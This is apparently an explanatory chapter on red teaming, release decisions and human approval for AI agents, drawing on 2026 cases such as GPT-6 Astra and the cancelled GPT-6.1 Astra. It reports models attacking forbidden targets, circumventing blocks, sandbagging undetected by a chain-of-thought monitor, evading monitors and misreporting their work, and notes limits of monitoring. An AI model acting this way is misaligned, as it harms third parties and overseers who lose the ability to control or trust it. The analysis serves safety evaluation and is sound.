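Someone must be available at any hour to act on a serious report once staff have confirmed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a rapid-response programme that investigates and addresses new jailbreaks around the clock. For the email assistant, the person on call should be able to switch off outside messages immediately and leave the choice of a lasting repair until the morning.

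Whoever finds a weakness also has to tell those who can fix it, and usually waits to publish until they have fixed it. When Astra discovered unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system during testing, OpenAI reported them to the maintainers and withheld the products' names because some systems might still be vulnerable. Deciding whom to tell about an attack on a language model is harder, because the attack may also work on competitors' models. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full set of attacks to the British and American government institutes, but gave each partner company only the attacks on its own models and on open models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the study, but the other companies would not automatically receive them. Those companies can still ask the organisers to test a model against the full set.

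### How an incident becomes a test

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built the test that plants a second copy of the answer outside some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks. The copy sits in a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable target that shows whether an agent will attack without permission. One honeypot was a package server, like the one the agents had taken over, and had a flaw that let an ordinary user become its administrator.

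GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI published the 56 percent figure shortly before Astra's release. The system card gives 55.4 percent and the launch announcement gives 48.2 percent, so Sol's exact rate is less certain than the difference between the models. Astra solved the assigned task in 1.3 percent of cases.

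OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra's result is stronger evidence of a broad change in behaviour than if the model had been trained on honeypots. Some doubt remains because Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible. A model may behave better when its reasoning identifies a possible test than it would in real work.

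The incident also led to a test based on the agents' message board. OpenAI set up a simulated board containing instructions to act improperly and gave the models an unrelated browsing task. Sol interacted with the board in 84 percent of cases and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of cases and never followed the instructions. OpenAI also fixed the original evaluation's setup by switching to a version of ExploitGym that stays offline and doesn't let agents install packages during a run.

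Related tests were less reassuring than the honeypot result, which on its own could have led a team to conclude that the problem was solved. When an error or warning blocked Astra during office tasks, it looked for a way around the restriction 19 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task, in some cases by trying to get malicious code into other people's software projects. It attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. Astra sometimes recognised that the environment was simulated, so its behaviour on real systems might differ.

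### Raising the attacker's cost

Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but cannot rule it out, so they aim to make attacks unprofitable. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, an old software flaw in which data spills into neighbouring memory. Buffer overflows still exist, but layers of protection and safer design have made them much less of a problem.

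The number of attempts an attacker needs per success is a useful measure because it can show progress even while every system remains breakable. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so attackers did not run out of working attacks even against Claude Opus 4.5.

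The attacker's gain depends on how often they can reuse an attack. Suppose it costs $2,000 to find an injection, and each stolen document is worth $500. Stealing one document from one company loses money, but if 1,000 companies use the same assistant, the cost per company is only $2. The assistant's seller therefore has to compare the cost of an attack with the gain from all its customers. Fast repairs help because they leave the attacker less time to reuse the injection before having to pay for another.

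The economic argument is weaker for attackers who want to do damage rather than make money. It doesn't apply to an agent that breaks rules while pursuing its task, because there is no attacker for the expense to deter. Permissions and isolation matter more in such cases.

Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of red teaming and repairs, which it calls break-fix cycles. Because a repair can create a new risk, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continual attack and defence may work better. More rounds don't guarantee progress, though. If the company retrains the email assistant on every injection its testers have found, the model may learn to recognise those injections and little else.

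The company can find out whether its repairs work by giving each new version to testers who had no part in the previous repair, with the same access and the same amount of time. If the first tester steals the dummy document in an afternoon, the second needs three days and the third still hasn't succeeded after two weeks, the repairs are working, as long as the assistant still does its ordinary work. If each new tester succeeds in an afternoon with a different trick, the assistant has only learned to resist old attacks. More training is then unlikely to help much, and the team should go back to the list of permissions.

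## Deciding whether to release the system

Testers and product teams could attack and repair the email assistant indefinitely, so someone has to decide when it is good enough to release. Suppose the latest tester has failed for two weeks to steal the dummy document, but the assistant can still write to outside addresses. The people responsible could accept the remaining risk because the sales team needs those messages. They could also let only the sales team send them and give everyone else a more limited assistant.

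The company that develops the model behind the assistant has a harder decision, because a model that can break into well-protected networks endangers people who never chose to use it. The largest developers have published in advance how they will decide, in documents called safety frameworks. These deal mainly with severe harm such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. The theft of a tax document falls far below their thresholds, so the assistant's owner still needs its own rules.

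### From capability to approval

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. To check whether a model has reached one, testers switch off its safeguards and try to get its best possible performance. A poor result may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. OpenAI describes its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound on what the model can do.

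A test result can depend on how the testers count refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert score of 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and it may have known the answers. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra exceeded the warning level in three of four such evaluations, so OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the lower of the framework's two capability levels.

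A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, which weakens any finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

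If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards withstand attack. Most of the red team's evidence bears on this question. The developer has a clear reason to delay release if the red team defeats the safeguards, but a weaker reason to go ahead if it fails to.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Nobody can calculate it for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the people deciding have to judge it from how often attacks still work, who could carry them out, how much harm they could do, and how quickly the operator would notice. The person who then has to sign off should see the worst results as well as the averages, and needs enough authority to stop a launch that colleagues have already scheduled.

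### Three companies' rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all cover these steps. The table describes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the third version of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) and the third version of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025). OpenAI applied the definition of Critical hacking ability from its April 2025 version to Astra.

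| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI | Thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and loss of control |
| Safeguards | Required before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Assessed together with capabilities and threats in regular Risk Reports | Set out in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use |
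| Residual risk | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The Risk Report gives an overall judgement of the risk | The safety case must show that the risk is manageable |
| Sign-off | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and company leaders decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI's rules are the easiest for outsiders to check, because a Critical rating triggers duties the company named beforehand. Anthropic used to work in a similar way, but now relies more on an overall argument about risk. This can cover dangers that no threshold describes, but it leaves more to the writer's judgement. None of the three companies defines acceptable residual risk as a number, and each makes the final decision itself.

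The people who sign off can release the model, restrict it, delay it or cancel it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High, with the same safeguards as their predecessors. A developer can restrict a model by admitting only organisations it has checked, or by blocking certain tasks for everyone else. A delay is useful only if the developer knows what it has to improve. A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, but if it runs the model on its own computers, it can reverse its decision after release. Anthropic did this when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a jailbreak.

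### Claude Mythos Preview: selected users only

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. The main evidence concerned the model's capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model completed the attack's 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

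Red teaming mattered less to this decision. Limiting access to selected users reduces misuse without relying on a filter that an outsider might bypass, although the selected organisations still have to keep their accounts secure.

Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company's extra caution speaks well of its judgement in this case, but different leaders could have released the model without breaking the policy.

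The restriction did not keep the ability rare for long. According to Yellow, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Anthropic later made comparable ability more widely available by selling Claude Fable with safeguards that block certain hacking tasks. Much then depended on whether those safeguards could withstand attack, and a jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension.

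### GPT-6 Astra: delay, then release with limits

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, meaning systems whose owners have closed known weaknesses and added extra protection. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

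OpenAI first tested Astra on known flaws using ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100 percent, but some of this success may have come from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

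OpenAI's security experts then asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could divide the work among as many as 64 agents. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's permissions into full control within 12 hours.

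*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports more mixed results. Astra solved 39 percent of the tasks that Irregular classed as hard, up from 17 percent for Sol, but none of the seven in the most difficult class. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own evidence of attacks on hardened software came from one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, but it chose the stricter one, which obliged it to protect the model during development as well as after release.

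#### The UK institute's result

On December 1, AISI published independent evidence for the Critical rating. It had tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

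| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, and at 95 percent confidence the true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent. Even that rate would be alarming at this price.

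The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do without safeguards, but not what a member of the public could make the released product do or whether alert defenders would have stopped the attack.

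AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, before its release, but did not publish the result until about two weeks after the launch. For GPT-6 Astra, public confirmation came three months after release. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer. To show that a model lacks an ability, developers need tests that it still fails, and models are now solving such tests faster than people can build them.

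#### Did the safeguards hold?

On a fixed set of jailbreaks meant to elicit hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time and Sol 59 percent. The gap somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The test also covered the model alone, and a 91.5 percent refusal rate is not very high in that case, because an attacker can keep trying different jailbreaks.

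The more relevant red teaming attacked the model and its other safeguards together. In one part of this work, running Astra took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 AI chip, not counting the attackers' computing. OpenAI also gave four outside companies a special connection that told them which layer of protection had blocked an attempt. The companies looked for jailbreaks that unlocked a wide range of forbidden hacking help without making the model much worse at hacking, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Their failure to find any is weak evidence that no others exist, since OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks, which the company then addressed.

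Alignment testing looks at what a model does when no attacker is pushing it. OpenAI needed this evidence too, because a model with Astra's abilities could cause a cyberattack on its own initiative. In the honeypot test built after the Hugging Face incident, Astra left the forbidden targets alone. Another test measured how often a model tried to get around a safety check that had just blocked one of its commands. Sol did so 5 percent of the time, mostly by sending a similar command again, while Astra never did.

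#### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI acknowledged on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to carry out sabotage. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could use this control to escape a monitor while working as an agent.

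Monitoring of customers' agents also has limits. The monitor runs while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation, but the agent may do harm before the monitor reacts. With some types of connection that software developers use, the monitor cannot link separate requests from the same task or pause the agent automatically.

OpenAI reduced the risk by restricting Astra's most advanced hacking functions, first to a small group of testers and then to organisations and individuals it admits to a programme called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra completed 92 percent of requests for a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 2.4 percent without it. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals could use them too, so a stolen Daybreak account would be valuable. OpenAI requires individual members to switch on stronger account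 security.

OpenAI also delayed the model. It paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back a large training run for future versions until August 28. It announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient, and released the model on September 3. Outsiders had two days to examine the company's reasoning before the launch, and OpenAI published the full system card only on launch day.

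### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch the model in October. It was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

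In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

These were alignment tests, in which OpenAI compared the new model with the old one and found the new one worse in ways that matter for an agent. A false report is especially serious because people rely on an agent's account of its work to notice everything else it does wrong. A jailbreak test would probably have missed the problem, since nobody had to trick the model into misbehaving. A capability threshold would not have helped either, because OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical and could have applied the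 same rating and safeguards to the new one.

The same comparison would be useful for the email assistant. If a new version sends better replies but more often falsely claims to have asked for approval, the company can keep the old version. Comparing the two versions is much easier than deciding in the abstract how much dishonesty would be acceptable.

### Anthropic's separate delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He also describes several delays at Anthropic, which some news reports combined.

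Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve its misuse-detection classifiers, which did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. Red teaming informs this kind of judgement about safeguards. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph about another delay, this one to training. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Red teaming of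 the new model could not have prompted it either, because the model did not yet exist.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, even though it also quotes Amodei's separate statement about the classifiers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly describes a delay to training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its word. Outsiders can tell when the pretraining delay could end because it has a minimum length, but the pause on releases lasts until Anthropic decides the classifiers are good enough.

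### Can a company judge itself?

In all four cases, the company that had paid to develop the model also decided whether it was safe. The company chose most of the tests, saw the full results first and stood to lose money by delaying the release. Anthropic's risk report is a good test of how far outsiders can rely on such a judgement, because the company let METR examine part of the report.

Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called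 Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low matters as much as the finding that it is low. Good safeguards may keep the risk low even when a somewhat better model arrives. But if the risk is low only because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, it has to be reassessed with every upgrade. Models went from solving AISI's small, weakly defended network to solving Zero Energy in about eight months, which suggests that limited ability won't keep the risk low for long.

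METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers confidential material. The case also shows that a company's self-assessment can reach a defensible conclusion for unsound reasons.

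The companies can reply that they have repeatedly acted against their commercial interest. OpenAI gave Astra a higher rating than the evidence strictly required, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although it had announced nothing that would have forced it to. Anthropic has held back several models. These decisions were costly, which counts against the view that safety frameworks are only for show. But the public mostly learns of such decisions when a company or a journalist discloses them, and has no comparable list of the times worried staff were overruled.

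### Pressure from rivals

A company that waits to release a system may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the dangerous ability reaches the public anyway. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, saying that a pause by one developer alone would mainly change who leads. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, which is difficult because training runs are easy to hide.

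Five months later, Anthropic delayed its own pretraining by six weeks without such an agreement. This is compatible with its earlier position, since six weeks is far shorter than an open-ended pause, but it shows that a company can bear some competitive disadvantage alone. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

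Amodei also argues that careful companies can put pressure on careless ones, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose the company for a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to explain this to the employers they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those employers become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for an inexpensive practice, such as publishing a test. It is less clear that recruits can persuade a rival to give up months of revenue, and Amodei wants legislation as well.

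Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it relies too much on what the United States can do alone. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is. A delay of weeks or months is useful if better classifiers and monitoring solve most of the problem, but it changes little if nobody yet knows how to align a much more capable model.

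### Rules that can change

A framework constrains a company only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic's policy once committed the company to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready, but the February 2026 version weakened that commitment and made the policy depend more on what other developers do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the adjustment. Both companies' rules now make allowances for competition, though they were supposed to limit its influence.

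A company can have legitimate reasons to revise a threshold, including correcting early mistakes. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some unfinished versions of Astra had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had only one right answer. It also replaced hacking tests that recent models pass too easily. For its new tests of whether a model could help design a novel biological weapon, OpenAI set the warning levels through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing them was difficult.

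The timing of a threshold change is more informative than the fact that it happened. Outsiders can judge a developer's reasons on their merits if it raises a threshold before testing a model, but they should want much stronger evidence if the model has already crossed the old one. A company can make such changes easier to judge by reporting each new model's results under both the old rule and the new one. OpenAI did this one last time with the biology tests it was retiring.

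### When the danger comes before release

A decision about public release comes too late for some risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Employees also usually work with a new model for some time before customers do, and during that time an insider could misuse it, a thief could steal its weights, or the model could take harmful actions by itself.

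OpenAI now requires some approval before internal use as well. Its staff must run alignment evaluations that can block a model. OpenAI restricted use of Astra for a period before making it more widely available as a coding agent, and it encrypts the model's saved versions. The company also paused internal work that did not meet its new rules until the work complied.

Anthropic also plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train future ones, according to CyberScoop. The wait gives testers time to find a flaw before the flaw can affect the next model. These measures only partly answer the objection, because the early testers have to use the model before anyone knows how it behaves. The first tests therefore need the strongest containment.

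### Who outside the company can intervene

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over release. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through documented adversarial testing, or red teaming. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

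A developer doesn't need the EU's permission to release a model. But under the act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

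California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and says how far outsiders took part. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

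SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for ignoring its own threshold or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the threshold or give the state the power to approve a release, so a developer with weak rules can comply by following them.

The US federal testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September and, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. An accord can create expectations and make refusal embarrassing, but advocating a test does not create the legal power to require it.

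Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. He suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause in training is warranted. The center would then need to see confidential test results, as METR did at Anthropic.

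## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Once the company releases its email assistant, someone has to decide which of its actions need the employee's approval. The assistant would save her no time if she had to approve every step, but if it never asked for approval, she would find out about a stolen tax document only after the theft.

### The argument for human approval

The argument has four premises:

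1. Testing leaves some failures undiscovered.
2. Some actions are irreversible.
3. A person can catch some failures that the system misses.
4. Someone must be answerable for what the system does.

There is strong evidence that testing misses faults. OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra after the old ones had stopped working. But ordinary software has undiscovered faults too, and banks let it move money all day without anyone approving each payment. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gives a reason to treat AI models differently, which is that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights the way they can trace a traditional program's behaviour to specific code. Nor can anyone list in advance every email that might mislead the assistant. Still, the bank example shows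 that undiscovered faults alone do not justify requiring approval for every action. There is less reason to check a system as it builds up a record of safe use, at least until the model or its tools change.

Irreversibility matters because a later check can repair any other mistake. The company can restore a deleted email from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a tax document to a stranger. However, waiting for approval can also do permanent harm. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in a pilot approved by Utah, makes this argument. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Medical Economics (2026) quotes Doctronic's argument that renewing a blood pressure medicine after two unchanged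 years takes little clinical judgement, and that patients who can't get a timely renewal go without. Doctronic also cites an average wait of about 26 days for new patients to see a physician in major American cities.

A delay can do more harm than the error it prevents, but Doctronic's figures don't show how often that happens. People stop taking medicines for many reasons that a faster renewal would not fix, and many patients who need a renewal already have a doctor. The relevant comparison is between an AI that renews prescriptions on its own and one whose renewals a doctor approves, perhaps the same day. If even a day is too long, the system could issue a few days' supply and let the doctor decide on the rest.

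A reviewer is useful only if she notices errors that the system missed. *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the State of Utah to the medical licensing board, reports that in early results from Doctronic's pilot, the clinicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. When a clinician and the AI disagree, then, the clinician may be wrong, and her review could replace a good decision with a worse one. But we can learn little from high average agreement about the rare dangerous cases that approval is meant to catch. People also have information that the system lacks. For example, the employee knows whether she promised anyone her tax documents, but the assistant can only check her mail.

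Accountability is the weakest reason to require a person's approval for individual actions. A company can be liable for its software's mistakes even if nobody approved the actions, and a reviewer who has no realistic chance of spotting an error may take the blame for it. Utah separates accountability from approval. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the state's pilots goes out under a licensed physician's name, even if no physician reads it first. The companies must also carry insurance against claims or set aside their own money to cover them. Under the state's contract with one of these companies, Nolla Health (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), the company is fully responsible for monitoring and cannot disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

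Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't worked out whether the company behind the AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Whatever they decide, a physician whose name is on prescriptions she never reads should at least be able to suspend the system.

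### When approval is worth its cost

Most of these objections concern costs and probabilities, which a simple rule can combine. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and d the chance that a reviewer catches it. The expected loss is p × L without a review and p × L × (1 − d) with one, so the review reduces the expected loss by p × L × d.

Each review also has a cost, c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. And she will sometimes refuse a good action. If she does so with probability f, and each mistaken refusal costs B, the expected loss from these refusals is (1 − p) × f × B. Approval is worth requiring when:

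**p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × B**

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones but also refuses one good action in 1,000. Suppose also that a mistaken refusal costs $10,000 for the transfer and $20 for the purchase.

| | Irreversible transfer | Reversible purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is harmful | $2,000,000 | $200 |
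| Expected benefit of review | $100 | $0.01 |
| Reviewer's time and delay | $5 | $0.50 |
| Expected loss from blocked good actions | $10 | $0.02 |

The transfer should wait for approval, but the purchase should not, because even a perfect reviewer would save at most two cents on it. That estimate is generous because it assumes the company loses the whole $200, when it could probably return the goods.

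High stakes do not justify a review if d is close to zero. If the reviewer approves almost everything and catches only one harmful transfer in 100, the benefit falls from $100 to $2, but the review still costs $15. At these prices, she has to catch at least 7.5 percent of harmful transfers. If she catches none, the review saves nothing, however large the transfer is. The company then needs another safeguard, such as allowing payments only to known suppliers, or it can remove the agent's ability to make transfers.

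The chance of harm is hard to establish. Testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it is below one in 10,000. After 300 such trials, the chance of harm could still be as high as 1 percent, and reviewing the transfer would then be worth $10,000. A company that knows little about its agent therefore has good reason to require approval at first for actions that could cause large losses.

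The chance that an action is harmful also depends on what the agent has just been doing. Suppose the chance that its next purchase is harmful rises to one in 100 after it reads a stranger's web page, which may contain an injection. Reviewing that $200 purchase is now worth $1, about twice what the review costs. If the agent had read only the company's own catalogue, the same purchase could go ahead without approval.

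Attackers can also avoid review by splitting a large transaction into small ones. Someone who can't get a $2 million transfer past the reviewer might make the agent place 10,000 orders of $200 each. No single order would justify a review, so the company should also limit how much the agent can spend in a day.

The rule treats a $2 million loss as 10,000 times as bad as a $200 loss. That is reasonable for a large company that makes thousands of transfers, but a small company should give the large loss more weight if a single bad transfer would bankrupt it.

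The company can sort actions into a few classes and check whether each class clearly passes or fails, since nobody will estimate these numbers for every email. Developers who write specifications for coding agents already do something similar when they require approval for destructive, financial or external actions, most of which could cause a large loss. The company can also reduce the loss, for example by having the mail server hold each outgoing message for ten minutes or by keeping deleted files for a month. The employee can then correct a mistake without having approved the action beforehand.

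### Four forms of oversight

Approval before each action is one of several ways to keep a person in control.

| Form | What it means for the email assistant | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A message waits until the employee approves it | Rare actions with large or permanent consequences | Good actions have to wait too |
| Supervision with a stop button | An administrator watches the outgoing mail and can halt the assistant | Long tasks in which harm builds up slowly | Fast harm is over before anyone reacts |
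| Sampling afterwards | Someone reads a tenth of the messages each month | Frequent actions with small, reversible consequences | It cannot prevent harm and misses rare failures |
| Fixed limits | The mail server rejects unknown outside addresses | Harm that a simple rule can describe | They block legitimate exceptions |

A stop button is useful only if the supervisor can press it before the harm occurs. If an agent sends one message a second and the supervisor takes two minutes to notice a problem and stop it, 120 messages will already have gone out. The supervisor also has to be willing to press the button, as the missed chance before the Hugging Face break-in showed. Stopping can also cause problems if, for example, the agent has moved only half of a customer's records to a new system, so designers should decide in advance how it can stop safely.

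Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often a system fails but a poor way to find a particular failure. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 messages in a month and five of them leak data. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the messages has only about a 41 percent chance of seeing any of the five. She would do better to concentrate on messages with attachments or new recipients, though she should still read some random ones, because a leak may not look the way she expects.

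With fixed limits, a person makes the decision once, when she writes the rule and has time to think about it. The limits apply however fast the system acts, but they don't prevent harm that stays within them.

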